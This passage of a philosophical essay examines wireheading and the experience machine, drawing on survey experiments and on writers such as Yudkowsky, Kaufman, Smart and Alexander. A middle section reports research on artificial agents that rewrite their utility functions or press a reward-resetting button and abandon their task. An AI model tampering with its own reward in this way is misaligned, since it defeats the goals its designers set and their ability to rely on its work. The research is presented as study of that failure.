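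The objection that best fits an undeceived wirehead is one Nozick added in 1989, that people want their emotions, or at least the important ones, "to be based upon facts that hold and to be fitting". The wirehead's contentment isn't based on any facts, but that isn't obviously a fault. A good mood that is about nothing hasn't clearly failed in the way a false belief has, and nobody criticizes a person for waking up cheerful for no reason. The mood starts to look wrong when something happens that calls for a different feeling and it doesn't change, because it has then cut the person off from something that matters to them, or used to. So the appeal to reality, when applied to an undeceived wirehead, is mainly a complaint that her feelings no longer respond to anything.

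### Would people really refuse?

Nozick assumed that his readers would refuse the machine, and for decades almost nobody tested this. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, surveyed four first-year university classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy. Each student read one of seven versions of the story. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 66 (about 84 per cent) chose reality.

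Their explanations were less impressive. About a third of those who refused rejected the terms of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 9 per cent said that coming out every two years would be depressing, which is a good hedonist reason. Some said they had responsibilities to other people. Weijers also attributed about 10 per cent to overactive imagination, including students who found the machine "scary or unnatural". That seems harsh, because Nozick himself objects to the machine's artificiality.

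Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help much. Guido Löhr (2018) gave professional philosophers several versions of the story and found that their answers were only slightly more consistent than other people's. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers had misimagined the story in one of these ways, compared with 39 per cent of laypeople. One philosopher chose reality because his girlfriend would be sad.

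Bramble responds to such findings by asking whether plugging in would be best for someone if the machine worked perfectly, instead of asking whether people would choose to plug in. He says most people still answer no. The new question addresses worries about the machine breaking down, but a less conscious bias could still affect people's answers.

### Waking up in the machine

The best-known challenge to Nozick came from Felipe De Brigard, who reversed the thought experiment in 2010. In his version, which Ross (2022) quotes in full in *A Response to The Experience Machine*, a stranger tells you that someone has plugged your brain into an experience machine by mistake, and that everything you remember is the product of a computer program. You may stay connected, in which case he will erase your memory of the conversation, or you may "go back to your real life".

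De Brigard gave undergraduates three versions of this scenario. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54 per cent chose to return to their real life when the story gave no details of it, 13 per cent when it said they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison in West Virginia, and 50 per cent when it said they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco. In a follow-up, De Brigard told students only that life outside was "not at all like" the one they knew, and 59 per cent chose to stay in the machine.

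If people cared most about contact with reality, nearly everyone should have chosen to leave the machine, at least when their real life was in Monaco. De Brigard's explanation was status quo bias, the tendency to prefer the way things already are because people give more weight to the disadvantages of a change than to its advantages. For example, a man may keep his savings in a poor fund he inherited but would never have picked. On this account, people refuse Nozick's machine because it would change the life they are used to, and De Brigard's students stayed for the same reason, since they imagined that they were already used to life inside.

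There is good evidence for status quo bias. *Revisiting status quo bias* (Xiao, Lam and colleagues, 2021) repeated four scenarios from the original demonstration of the bias. It found strong support in the three about budgets, investments and college jobs, but did not find the bias in the fourth, a choice of car colour.

De Brigard's numbers don't show that a preference for keeping what we have explains everything, though. If people cared only about that, they should choose to stay in the machine about as often as they choose to stay in reality. In Weijers's survey, 84 per cent kept their real lives. Only 46 per cent of De Brigard's students kept their machine lives when they knew nothing about the alternative, and 59 per cent when they knew it would be very different. Basil Smith ran a similar test in 2011 on a more varied group from two countries and got 71 per cent, after stressing that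 people would have to start life afresh. That is still lower than 84 per cent, so people seem to have some reason besides habit for preferring reality.

This comparison is rough, because the groups differed and De Brigard never gave his students Nozick's original question. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, puts De Brigard's groups at only 24 students each, so the gap between 54 and 50 per cent is one person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy overstates De Brigard's result by comparing the large majority who refuse Nozick's machine with the 13 per cent who chose reality, a figure that represents three students who would rather go to prison than stay in the machine.

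### Is it only habit?

Preferring one's present life isn't always a bias, because that life includes particular people. Anyone who leaves De Brigard's machine for a real life in Monaco loses everyone they thought they knew. Smith raised this objection, and Weijers reported a test of it in a 2018 talk.

Weijers asked 140 American adults to imagine that it was 2062 and they had been offered a permanent place in an experience machine. Life there would be vastly more enjoyable, with no illness, but they would meet only improved copies of real people. He told them to ignore the effects on their families and say what would be best for themselves. Forty-two per cent said they should accept. A second group of 101 read the same story, except that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would be out of reach either way. In this group, 68 per cent said they should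 accept.

So a good part of what people were defending in the first story was probably the company of people they loved. Without it, two thirds preferred the copies. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that contact with reality matters enormously in itself, but it doesn't support hedonism much either, because a hedonist should have accepted the machine in both stories.

Weijers also found that people were more likely to accept the first offer if they had felt depressed in the past week or were interested in virtual reality. He warned that he was "fishing", since he had tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests. But the result about depression makes sense, because someone whose real life is miserable gives up less by leaving it.

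### Choosing for Boris

Weijers (2014) tried to remove the status quo from the story. In this version, reprinted in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017), a stranger named Boris has just found out that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and he will forget having chosen. Students had to say what was best for Boris, ignoring everybody else. About 55 per cent of 77 students picked the machine, compared with 16 per cent who would plug into Nozick's machine.

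Status quo bias may explain only part of this result, because the story differs from Nozick's in several ways. An earlier round in 2011 helps to separate their effects. In that round, 75 of 124 students (60 per cent) recommended the machine when Boris had already spent half his life in it, compared with 45 of 93 (48 per cent) when he was simply a stranger offered a place. His time in the machine therefore added about 12 points, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Asking about a stranger and cleaning up the story seem to have made a bigger difference.

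Weijers thinks people judge more rationally when their own lives aren't involved. That may be right, but people may also settle for less on a stranger's behalf. A nurse might be satisfied that an old man she has never met is comfortable, but want much more than comfort for her own father. If so, the answers about Boris partly reflect the lower standards we have for strangers' lives.

The earlier story also said that people in the machine really made their own decisions, while in the later one they only *felt* as if they did. Support for the machine fell from 60 to 55 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the loss of real choices doesn't seem to have troubled the students much.

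Rowland noticed that Boris's machine offered him far more pleasure than reality did. Someone could think that reality matters and still send him back to the machine, because they think the extra pleasure outweighs what he loses. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way and gave it to 81 people online. Seventy-three of them, or 90 per cent, said he should choose reality.

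The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses this survey because it didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, as a hedonist would. This is a flaw, but it may not invalidate the survey, because Rowland also asked people to explain their answers. Only one of the 73 said it made no difference, and most said that reality mattered in itself.

The freebie problem, as critics call it, is more serious. If two lives are equally pleasant, anyone who thinks there is even a one per cent chance that reality matters should choose the real one, since they lose no pleasure by doing so. Rowland's result therefore suggests that people give reality some weight, but it can't show whether they give it a lot.

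Taken together, these surveys most naturally suggest that people care about both reality and pleasure and will trade one for the other. They choose reality when Boris loses nothing by it, and the machine when it gives him much more enjoyment. In De Brigard's story, a majority would rather stay deceived than go to prison. Hedonists can't accept this trade-off as a correct account of value, because they give reality no weight of its own. But it also gives little support to the view that a lack of contact with reality is enough to condemn a wirehead's life, however happy she is.

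The surveys don't settle what is good for people. Whether Boris's life in the machine is good doesn't depend on how many people favour it, so the 84 per cent who refused Nozick's offer didn't make it bad. The surveys matter because the argument against hedonism starts from people's judgements and explains them by the value of reality. If those judgements depend on who is choosing, or on which life came first, the value of reality can't be the whole explanation.

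Weijers and Nicholls (2018) go further and reject the explanation, arguing that changing the status quo massively changes people's answers. In 2014, Weijers had concluded more mildly that his improved story gave no strong evidence for or against the view that only experience matters, which seems about right.

No replication of these surveys seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse the machine. He adds that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning in simulated experiences. But Second Life is a weak parallel, because its users know they are at a computer and meet other real people there. Their example shows that a meaningful experience doesn't need a physical setting, but it doesn't show that a lifetime of deception would do no harm.

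### A pill instead of a tank

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) tested a case closer to wireheading. In their short version of Nozick's story, 29 per cent of people would plug in. When they replaced the machine with a pill that gave pleasant experiences, 53 per cent would take it. 89 per cent would take a pill that improved their overall functioning without manipulating their experiences.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the pill and the experience machine can't be compared. The pill changes how people feel, perhaps as cocaine does, but not how they perceive the world. People deciding whether to take it would be choosing between pleasure and feelings that suit their situation, and contact with reality in Nozick's sense would have little to do with the choice.

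That complaint is fair if the pill is meant to test Nozick's argument, but it makes the pill the better experiment for wireheading, because an undeceived wirehead also sees the world as it is and feels better than it warrants. About half of the people asked were willing to take the pill. Some of them may have found pills less alarming than tanks, and a pill suggests something a person could stop taking, so the figure isn't an estimate of how many would accept a permanent implant.

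Kelly Inglis (2021) tested a much bleaker scenario. In her "universal pure pleasure machine", everyone in the world is connected to a device that gives a constant high like that of heroin, with no simulated world. She asked people, including students at a Chinese university, whether this was a good future that we should want to achieve. Only 5.3 per cent said yes.

The gap between 53 and 5.3 per cent is large, but Inglis changed many things at once. In her story the pleasure is constant and everybody has it, and she asked about the future of the world rather than what someone would choose for herself. Respondents may have been thinking about morality as much as well-being. Some may have imagined the high as boring, which contradicts the story, or found it disgusting. Her result is good evidence that most people reject a wireheaded future, but we can't tell from it whether they reject it because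 such happiness has no connection with reality, since her story contains hardly any reality to connect with.

### Could the wish for reality be a useful mistake?

Hedonists can concede the argument about surveys and admit that nearly everyone finds life in the machine worse, then explain why people would feel this way even if hedonism were true.

Bramble summarizes two such explanations. Matthew Silverstein (2000) holds that people's intuitions about well-being tend to follow their desires, and that they have learned from experience to want contact with reality. A woman who knows which of her friends are loyal, and whether the ice will hold her weight, usually ends up happier than one who doesn't care to find out. Desires that lead to happiness get stronger over time, while the desire for happiness itself gets weaker, because people who pursue happiness directly tend not to find it. People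 therefore come to care about reality for its own sake and feel that happiness is not enough, even though they developed this feeling because caring about reality made them happier.

Roger Crisp (2006) tells a similar story about evolution. Early humans who valued honesty were harder to deceive and understood the world better, so they were more likely to survive and reproduce. Those who thought achievement mattered in itself were better hunters, and others rewarded them with food and status. We descend from these people and have inherited their attitudes.

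If either story is right, the wish for reality stops being useful in the experience machine. Losing touch with the facts usually leads to misery sooner or later, but Nozick stipulates that it never will in the tank. A tourist on a glass floor high above a city may feel a strong urge to step back. That urge is easy to explain and usually sensible, but it is mistaken on that floor. Hedonists can say the same about the urge to refuse the machine.

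Silverstein's version has a weakness that Crisp's lacks. To explain the intuition entirely by the pursuit of pleasure, he has to hold that pleasure lies behind every desire. But most people turn down the machine even though it offers them more pleasure, which looks like a clear counterexample. He can reply that an unconscious desire for pleasure drives their refusal, but he would need evidence for that.

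Bramble raises further problems for both philosophers. Neither explains how wanting contact with reality for oneself leads to judging that it is good for people in general. They also need to say which intuitions about well-being *are* trustworthy, because nobody can work out a theory of well-being without relying on some. Bramble's own case is also hard for them to explain. He doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake, or values authenticity and achievement in the way Crisp describes, but he still finds it highly intuitive that plugging in would not be best.

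A more general answer is that the origin of a desire doesn't settle whether its object matters. Parents love their children at least partly because ancestors who did so left more descendants, but hardly anyone concludes that the children's lives have no value. An explanation of this kind can still weaken the evidence, because if people would feel that reality matters whether or not it does, the feeling alone is a poor reason to believe it. That doesn't make the belief false, so the hedonist has shown at most that the question is still open.

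Natural selection shaped our wish for pleasure as well as our wish for reality. If that origin discredits the wish for reality, it should also discredit the wish for pleasure, which would leave hedonists with nothing to recommend.

Hedonists can reply that nobody needs an intuition to know that pleasure is good, because anyone feeling it can tell, just as anyone with a toothache can tell that pain is bad. Nobody can feel the value of contact with reality in this way, since Nozick stipulates that life in the machine feels exactly the same as real life. This is a respectable reason to trust the judgement that pleasure is good over the judgement that contact with reality is. But hedonists also claim that *nothing else* is good in itself, and nobody can learn that from feeling pleasure.

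## What besides happiness would a wireheaded future lack?

In 2011 a writer called muflax asked readers of the forum LessWrong for a good reason not to become a wirehead. The post, "Why no wireheading?", collected the arguments against wireheading and ranked them from weak to very weak. Muflax thought most of them were circular. For example, the objection that a wireheaded civilization would have no art works only if art is worth having apart from the enjoyment it gives, which hedonists deny.

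Muflax asked the question sincerely, finding wireheading attractive but deliberately taking no position on it, and suspected that so many thoughtful opponents must have noticed something. Muflax could not understand talk of valuing friendship or discovery for its own sake, and compared it to someone reporting the presence of the Holy Ghost. She certainly feels something, but she may not be able to tell it from indigestion. Muflax's simpler account was that people predict which actions will bring good feelings and then do them, so someone who gets what she wanted and feels no better has just predicted badly.

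Opponents have four main arguments besides the appeal to reality, and some of them answer this challenge much better than others.

### Many values or one?

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* is the best-known statement of the view that people value many things besides happiness. The futurist Greg Stock had told him that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery, and that real science couldn't compete because the pills would be more fun. Yudkowsky agreed this was possible and said he would therefore make sure never to take them.

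He doesn't deny that happiness matters, or that people usually do what makes them happy. A blogger who takes an ibuprofen for a headache feels less pain, but she may mainly have wanted to finish her post. A hedonist has to show that happiness is the *only* consequence worth caring about for its own sake, which is much harder than showing that it plays a part in every decision.

Yudkowsky doesn't think objects have value on their own either. He wouldn't value a screensaver that drew beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody saw them. A discovery has its full value, in his view, only if somebody has really discovered something and also takes joy in it. This is closer to multiplication than to addition. Suppose a discovery scores 8 for its substance and 9 for the joy, while the pill scores 0 and 10. Adding gives 17 against 10, so a slightly stronger pill or a cheaper one might win. Multiplying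 gives 72 against 0, and no pill can ever catch up. (Yudkowsky speaks of "full" value, so he may not put the pill quite at zero.)

He also cares how people come to be happy. He would think less of a future in which someone secretly controlled events to make everyone happy than of one people had made for themselves, even if nobody living in it could tell the difference.

At present, a society that pursues happiness also gets a good deal of art, friendship and freedom, because these are some of the main things that make people happy. Once a wire produces more happiness for less money, anyone who counts only happiness has no reason to keep them. Even if they enjoy concerts, an hour at one gives them less happiness than an hour on the wire.

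Yudkowsky thinks boredom helps protect people from a wireheaded future. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), he lists it with sympathy and consciousness as qualities without which the future would lose most of its value. He uses the word to mean an unwillingness to keep repeating something once there is nothing left to learn from it. People get bored with playing the same level of Super Mario Brothers, even if the colour of the pixels changes, but not with breathing, which they can't avoid, or with thinking, which can take endless forms.

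Boredom makes people leave the best thing they have found and try something else, but a mind could be intelligent without it. A machine built only to make paperclips would look for better methods until further searching was no longer worthwhile, then use the best one over and over. Aliens without boredom might play the most exciting level of the best video game ever found until the end of time. Or they might turn themselves into hedonium (also called orgasmium or utilitronium), which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible and nothing else. A wire that removed boredom along with every other discomfort would also remove people's protection against repeating one experience forever.

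One commenter asked whether this was the human idea of boredom or only Yudkowsky's, since plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year. Another mentioned people who have played Mario Kart thousands of times. People clearly differ in how much novelty they want, but even a devoted Mario Kart player might hesitate to repeat one identical lap forever.

In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky takes an example from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer, a character who lives as software, has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. A program picks his passions and changes them at random. He has already written more than three hundred comic operas and spent 67 years studying the brain. Yudkowsky calls the passage utterly horrifying because Peer learns nothing from the latest table leg that he hadn't learned from the earlier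 ones.

Yet over the centuries Peer has had a more varied life than almost anyone alive today, so lack of variety can't be the whole problem. It seems worse that his enthusiasm doesn't come from anything about table legs, since the program could have made him just as keen on noughts and crosses.

Yudkowsky doubts that interesting problems will run out, though if they did, Peer's table legs might be the best that anyone could hope for. Solving a Rubik's Cube for the first time makes the next one less fun, but it also prepares the solver for mathematics that was out of reach before, and a cleverer mind can enjoy puzzles that a chimpanzee can't even recognize as puzzles. He also points to the "busy beaver" problem, which is to find the longest time a computer program of a given size can run before it stops. No single method can find the answer for every size, so the larger cases may keep requiring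 new ideas. He calls this suggestive rather than conclusive. But one commenter thought that proving useless theorems for eternity, like Sisyphus with his boulder, would be more horrifying than orgasmium.

All this begs the question as a proof that wireheading is bad. It assumes that discovery and variety are worth having apart from how they feel, and muflax was asking for a reason to believe that. The same problem occurs in *against against boredom*, a reply to the idea of editing boredom out of people. It argues that the change would serve people's feelings and not their well-being, but to a hedonist those are the same thing.

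The value of pleasure can't be proved either. One reader answered muflax by copying the post with "torture" in place of "wireheading" and asking for a reason not to be turned into pure pain. Any answer has to assume that pain is bad. If hedonists may start from an assumption they can't prove, so may people who think things besides pleasure are worth wanting.

The claim that people only ever pursue good feelings is easier to test, and it does badly. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* uses the research on wanting and liking to argue that people act for other things besides pleasure. In the discussion, muflax pointed out that many people choose crude wireheading when they can get it, in the form of heroin or of games like *World of Warcraft* and *FarmVille*. But choices are a poor guide to what people enjoy, as Alexander argued in *Are wireheads happy?*

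This refutes muflax's psychological claim, but it doesn't show that the things Yudkowsky values are good in themselves. A compulsive gambler also wants something other than pleasure, and we don't conclude that gambling is good in itself.

### Whose goals should decide?

Defenders of wireheading often say that anyone who tried it would be glad she had. Suppose that is true, and that the mathematician is still deciding whether to have her implant. Today she cares mostly about her proof, her students and her brother, and a little about feeling good. She scores her two possible futures in two ways:

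| | Score by her present goals | Felt reward |
|---|---|---|
| Active life | 80 | 60 |
| Wireheading | 5 | 100 |

If she picks the future that best serves her present goals, she compares 80 with 5 and refuses. If she picks the one that will feel best, she compares 60 with 100 and accepts. Her predictions are the same either way, including that she will feel wonderful and have no regrets, but in the first case she isn't trying to maximize her later satisfaction.

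Most people care about both, so let *w* be the weight she gives to felt reward and 1 − *w* the weight she gives to her present goals. The two futures tie when

*80(1 − w) + 60w = 5(1 − w) + 100w*

which makes *w* equal to 75/115, or about 0.65. She refuses unless the feeling counts for roughly two thirds of her decision. The numbers are invented, so the threshold has no significance in itself, but she clearly doesn't have to be indifferent to happiness to turn the wire down.

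Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out the general case for artificial agents that can rewrite their own goals. Such an agent picks the plan with the highest total of

*u(step 1) + γ u(step 2) + γ² u(step 3) + …*

where *u* is its utility function, which scores each step from 0 to 1, and *γ* is a fraction that makes later steps count for less. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step with whatever utility function it will have by then. In one example, an agent playing chess finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always gives the answer 1. Every later step then gets full marks, so it has no more use for chess. A "realistic" agent foresees the same change but scores it with the function it has now. All it sees is a future of bad chess, and it leaves its goals alone.

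Everitt and colleagues also describe an "ignorant" agent, which doesn't foresee that changing itself will change what it does later. The human equivalent might be a man who tries heroin at a party because he is sure he will still care about his job on Monday. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to modify itself is harmless to an agent only if the agent foresees the effects and judges them by its current goals.

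People seem fairly realistic in this sense when they plan ahead. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, says he avoids becoming an addict because he judges addiction by what he cares about now. People also buy life insurance, though they won't be alive when it pays out. On muflax's account, they must be buying a warm feeling of having provided for their families. That may be part of it, but someone who wanted only the feeling would have little reason to check what the policy covers.

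People also learn by trial and error, as muflax emphasized, and then they can behave much less sensibly. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) describes an extreme example in which software agents had to learn to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They earned reward for reaching the goal and for relieving three artificial needs, such as a need to explore. The agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs, but in only 2 of 80 when Metoyer added a button that reset all the needs at once.

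Strangely, these agents didn't even do well at collecting reward. An agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75 per attempt, however often it pressed the button. The best plans used the button once or twice on the way to the goal and earned at least 1.46 on every layout Metoyer checked. The agents also didn't press obsessively like Olds's rats, since their behaviour stayed close to random. Subtracting 0.1 from their reward for each press was enough to make them learn the task in every run.

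These were simple programs that never planned anything, so they are a poor model of a mathematician. But a person with a wire in her head would learn from it whether she wanted to or not. Her present goals can lead her to refuse the operation, but once the wire is in, the current may change the goals she would need to refuse more stimulation.

*You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead* responds to a subtler objection, taken from a comment by Wei Dai, that a friendly AI might tell people they would prefer wireheading if they knew what it felt like. The essay answers that nobody can be wrong about what she wants, but this goes too far, since a boy who refuses to try a mango may well be wrong about whether he wants one. Trying the mango would mostly teach him what it tastes like, whereas using a wire would teach someone what it feels like and change her at the same time, so her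 approval afterwards is hard to interpret. It would be better to ask someone who had the wire taken out, waited until the craving was gone, and could still say whether she had been right to accept it.

Kaufman raises a related difficulty in *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences*. A good parent refuses a small child who insists on having a glowing coal, so present wishes shouldn't always be granted. But the child, who also wants not to be hurt, doesn't know that the coal would burn her, whereas the mathematician knows what she is turning down.

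Kaufman also imagines a future in which people usually retire at 30 to be wireheaded, and only a few refuse. If only happiness mattered, he thinks, it might be right for the government to wire the holdouts by force. He finds this repellent, and he sees that counting people's future preferences wouldn't rule it out, because the holdouts would want to stay wired once it was done. That standard would justify any operation that made its victims approve of it afterward.

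The argument from present goals avoids muflax's charge because it doesn't depend on a proof being worth more than pleasure. It requires only that the mathematician decide by what she cares about. For the same reason, it gives someone like muflax no reason to refuse. If a person's present goal is to feel as good as possible, wireheading scores 100 on both counts.

### Does the wirehead survive?

Suppose the mathematician has the operation anyway. The woman who leaves the clinic has the same face and perhaps the same memories, but she doesn't care about the proof and leaves her brother's letters unopened. Now suppose the surgeon had instead killed the mathematician painlessly and created a blissful stranger in her place. If nothing the mathematician cared about survives in either case, it is hard to see why she should much prefer the operation.

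Nozick called plugging into his machine "a kind of suicide". The description fits a permanent wirehead better, since the person in Nozick's tank still thinks she is writing her novel. Pearce wants to engineer happiness on a vast scale, but in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* he thinks pure utilitronium appeals to almost no one, partly because people expect that the undifferentiated bliss "wouldn't be me". Raising a person's happiness set point seems different to him because it would preserve most of their values, memories and preferences.

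Wireheading differs from the ordinary way people outgrow their goals. Nobody mourns when a girl who wanted only a pony grows up and forgets about ponies. She gains new interests as she loses old ones, and many of her attachments last through the change. A wirehead loses nearly all her interests and attachments at once and gains nothing to care about outside her own state. Advanced dementia is a closer comparison, and people are torn about whether the person is still there. A son may say that his mother is already gone and still visit her every Sunday.

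It makes little difference whether the change is gradual. A mathematician might accept a slightly stronger current each month without seeming to die in any one of them, but dementia can also destroy a person gradually. It matters much more whether the change can be undone. If turning off the current brought her back, with her temper and her interest in prime numbers, then her time on the wire was more like a long anaesthetic than a death.

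A hedonist can accept the comparison with death and ask what is so bad about death. Kaufman used to think it was bad because it can be painful, leaves other people grieving and cuts short a life that might have been joyful. Wireheading doesn't have to hurt, and it adds joy. That leaves the grief of relatives, who might get over it or wirehead themselves too. Kaufman notes that death looks much worse if preferences count, because many people very strongly prefer not to die.

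Muflax's charge still partly applies to this argument. The argument doesn't assume that art or knowledge is valuable, but it does assume that it matters whether the mathematician survives, not just whether somebody is happy. A hedonist who wants as much pleasure in the world as possible can reject that assumption. The argument works best against a selfish hedonist, because if she accepts the wire for her own pleasure and doesn't survive the operation, somebody else gets the pleasure.

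The objection that wireheading makes the earlier person disappear doesn't apply to a child who gets a wire at birth, because there was no earlier person. The child also has no present goals for the wire to frustrate. Kaufman considers a similar case, in which a pregnant woman drinks heavily and says that the baby doesn't care. A fetus too young to prefer anything can't object, but it seems wrong to ignore what the drinking will do to the child. But if a wire at birth harms a child who will never suffer, the harm must be what she misses. That again requires other things to matter besides happiness, and muflax demands a reason to believe they do.

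### What do wireheads owe other people?

A wirehead who lies in bed for forty years eats food that others grew and does nothing for anybody. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), the computer scientist Yampolskiy compares wireheading to forging banknotes, cheating in exams and buying good reviews. In each case someone takes the reward and skips the useful work that was supposed to earn it. Yampolskiy concludes that people object to wireheading because resources are scarce. If intelligent machines could supply practically unlimited wealth, wireheads would no longer be a drain on society, and he expects people would think less badly of them.

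He is right about the drain. People don't condemn a pensioner for living on her savings, and they have even less reason to condemn a wirehead whose food costs nobody anything. The comparison with forgery is also weak, because a forger cheats whoever accepts his banknotes, while a wirehead who has paid for her own care doesn't cheat anyone.

Yampolskiy also quotes a more optimistic view, that wireheads might be more productive than other people because pleasure and motivation are closely related. That would need a very different device from the ones in Olds's laboratory, which strongly motivated rats to press the pedal that delivered the stimulation.

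Duties to people who still suffer are harder to dismiss, because wealth doesn't end all suffering. Suppose a nurse could raise her own happiness from 6 to 10 by plugging in. She would gain 4 points a year, or 160 over forty years. But if by staying at work she would keep each of twenty patients one point happier than they would be without her, they would gain 800 points over the same period. A hedonist who counts everyone's happiness equally should therefore tell her to stay.

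If a machine could look after the patients just as well, her 800 points would fall to zero and the total would favour wireheading. So Yampolskiy's reply covers this duty too, provided that machines supply care as well as goods. Some kinds of care may be hard for machines to provide. When the mathematician's brother loses his wife, he may want his sister to come, and a tireless robot with a kind voice might be a poor substitute.

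One commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* saw no reason not to collapse into orgasmium once people had met their other obligations, such as preventing others' suffering elsewhere in the multiverse. That condition is demanding, because nobody knows how much suffering there is on other planets, or how much there will be in a million years. A civilization of wireheads would have to leave the work of preventing it to machines, and if the machines overlooked some suffering or stopped trying to prevent it, no wirehead would correct them.

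This argument avoids muflax's charge, since hedonists agree that pain is bad whoever feels it. But if machines could relieve everyone else's suffering, and kept doing so reliably, the duty would end, and so would this reason to refuse.

A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *This may be a minor nit, but… is this forum collectively anti-orgasmium* gives another reason that hedonists can accept. Making good hedonium would take a lot of science, and the first successful method probably wouldn't be the best one. If everyone used it, nobody would be left to find a better method, or to discover that hedonism was a mistake.

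Waiting also means giving up happiness in the meantime. Suppose that plugging in would immediately raise everyone's happiness from 60 to 100 points a year, and that ten more years of research would raise the 100 to 110. Each person would lose 400 points during the delay and then gain an extra 10 a year, so making up the loss would take forty years. A civilization that expected to last for thousands of years should wait. It should wait again if the next ten years of research looked as promising, but eventually the improvements would become too small to justify the delay, unless people still had serious doubts about hedonism itself.

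## Is the contempt for wireheads only a reaction to the scenery?

Many people despise wireheads before hearing any argument against wireheading. In his essay *Wirehead Gods On Lotus Thrones* (2014), Scott Alexander says he did too, until he noticed that his contempt vanished when he pictured much the same beings in nicer surroundings.

### From the dingy room to the throne

Alexander begins with posthumans, descendants of ours who have changed themselves so much that they are no longer human, and whose technology can do anything. Wealth means nothing to them, because anyone can have a mansion the size of a planet by editing a virtual world. They may still compete for computing power, but they all make the best possible moves, so any slight initial lead grows within fractions of a second and the competition is soon over.

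Sport would lose its point too. An athlete could win by typing a larger number into the computer that runs the universe. Anti-doping rules could require original human bodies, but spectators could still simulate the match molecule by molecule and know the result in advance. They could also work out from a painting exactly what was in the painter's mind, and no painting could enlighten them, because their ideas would already be in perfect order. They would have finished science, or have only to run the best-known algorithm for as long as it takes.

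Alexander thinks even the kindest version of this world sounds pretty boring. He reaches that conclusion rather quickly. People enjoy songs they know by heart, so understanding a painting completely needn't spoil it, and if Yudkowsky is right about the busy beaver problem, mathematics may never run out. But suppose these posthumans do have nothing left to do.

Some of them might limit their own powers to feel uncertain again. They might take on human brains and bodies, and even make themselves forget they were ever anything else, so that they aren't tempted to use their omnipotence whenever something hurts. Alexander gives a moderate probability to this having already happened, in which case we may be among them. Others might delete their capacity for boredom and their desire for art and science, and make themselves deliriously happy whatever happens.

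Alexander says people commonly consider wireheads an ignoble end for the human race. He pictures them in dingy rooms, taking endless hits of some super-drug and using only as much of their vast knowledge as it takes to keep the drug and nutrients flowing. He quotes the case report on Portenoy's patient and says it is unclear how much of such a state is happiness and how much is compulsion. He grants that wireheading is probably better than searching for something more interesting than setting one's athletic ability to an absurdly high number, but he still finds it hard not to feel contempt for wireheads.

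Then he reimagines the posthumans as Buddhas on vast lotus thrones. They know everything that happens in the universe and why, and they calmly accept all of it, from the fall of a sparrow to the destruction of a galaxy. Suffering and death disappeared long ago, so they have no duties. They sit and reflect on their own perfection, which gives them boundless joy.

Alexander is "pretty okay with this future", which surprises him because it seems a lot like the other one. He has replaced a dingy room with a throne and "drug-addled pleasure" with "cosmic bliss", and this looks to him more like a change in decoration than in substance. He ends by asking whether he should worry that so little can turn a dystopia into a utopia, but he doesn't answer.

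If the two futures differ only in their scenery, he has misjudged one of them, but comparing them doesn't show which. He may have been unfair to the wireheads, or he may be admiring addicts because their surroundings are attractive.

### Is "bliss" just a kinder word?

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had already suggested how a change of words could do this in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). He starts from Olds and Milner's rats and imagines a bald man with several electrodes sticking out of his skull, one for the pleasure of sex, one for eating, one for drinking and so on. Surely, Smart writes, this is not what all our ethical planning should lead to. He wants to say that people were made for higher things, though he knows that nobody made them for a purpose.

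Smart then removes the practical objections. Hedonists usually defend poetry against cruder pleasures by pointing to its "fecundity", Jeremy Bentham's word for a pleasure's tendency to lead to more pleasure. People who love poetry keep the interest for life and may become more sensitive to others, while whisky gives its drinkers headaches. But Smart imagines a man who does a full day's work, spends his evenings stimulating himself with the electrodes and suffers no after-effects. He then imagines medicine and engineering so advanced that most people can spend most of their time this way without going hungry or falling ill. The defence of poetry may then fail, Smart says, "in a world made safe for electrode operators". A pure hedonist would have to call this the perfect society that people have been striving for.

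Smart has no doubt that the man at the switch is contented and enjoying himself. He thinks we hesitate to call the man happy because we would be contented in his place but are not contented now at the prospect of being there. Smart once had the opposite experience with a cable car. When he bought his ticket, he knew he would soon be hanging over a chasm and wishing he hadn't bought it, yet he would have been annoyed if anyone had refused to sell it to him.

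Smart concludes that "happy" is mostly a description but partly an expression of approval. Nobody in constant pain counts as happy, whatever anyone thinks of his life. But a person who calls the electrode operator happy must also be content with the idea of the operator being in that state of mind, and of entering it too if given the chance.

If Smart is right, "cosmic bliss" and "drug-addled pleasure" might describe the same feeling and differ only in what the speaker thinks of it. Someone who says that the lotus gods are blissful while the wireheads are merely high would then have stated a preference without giving a reason for it.

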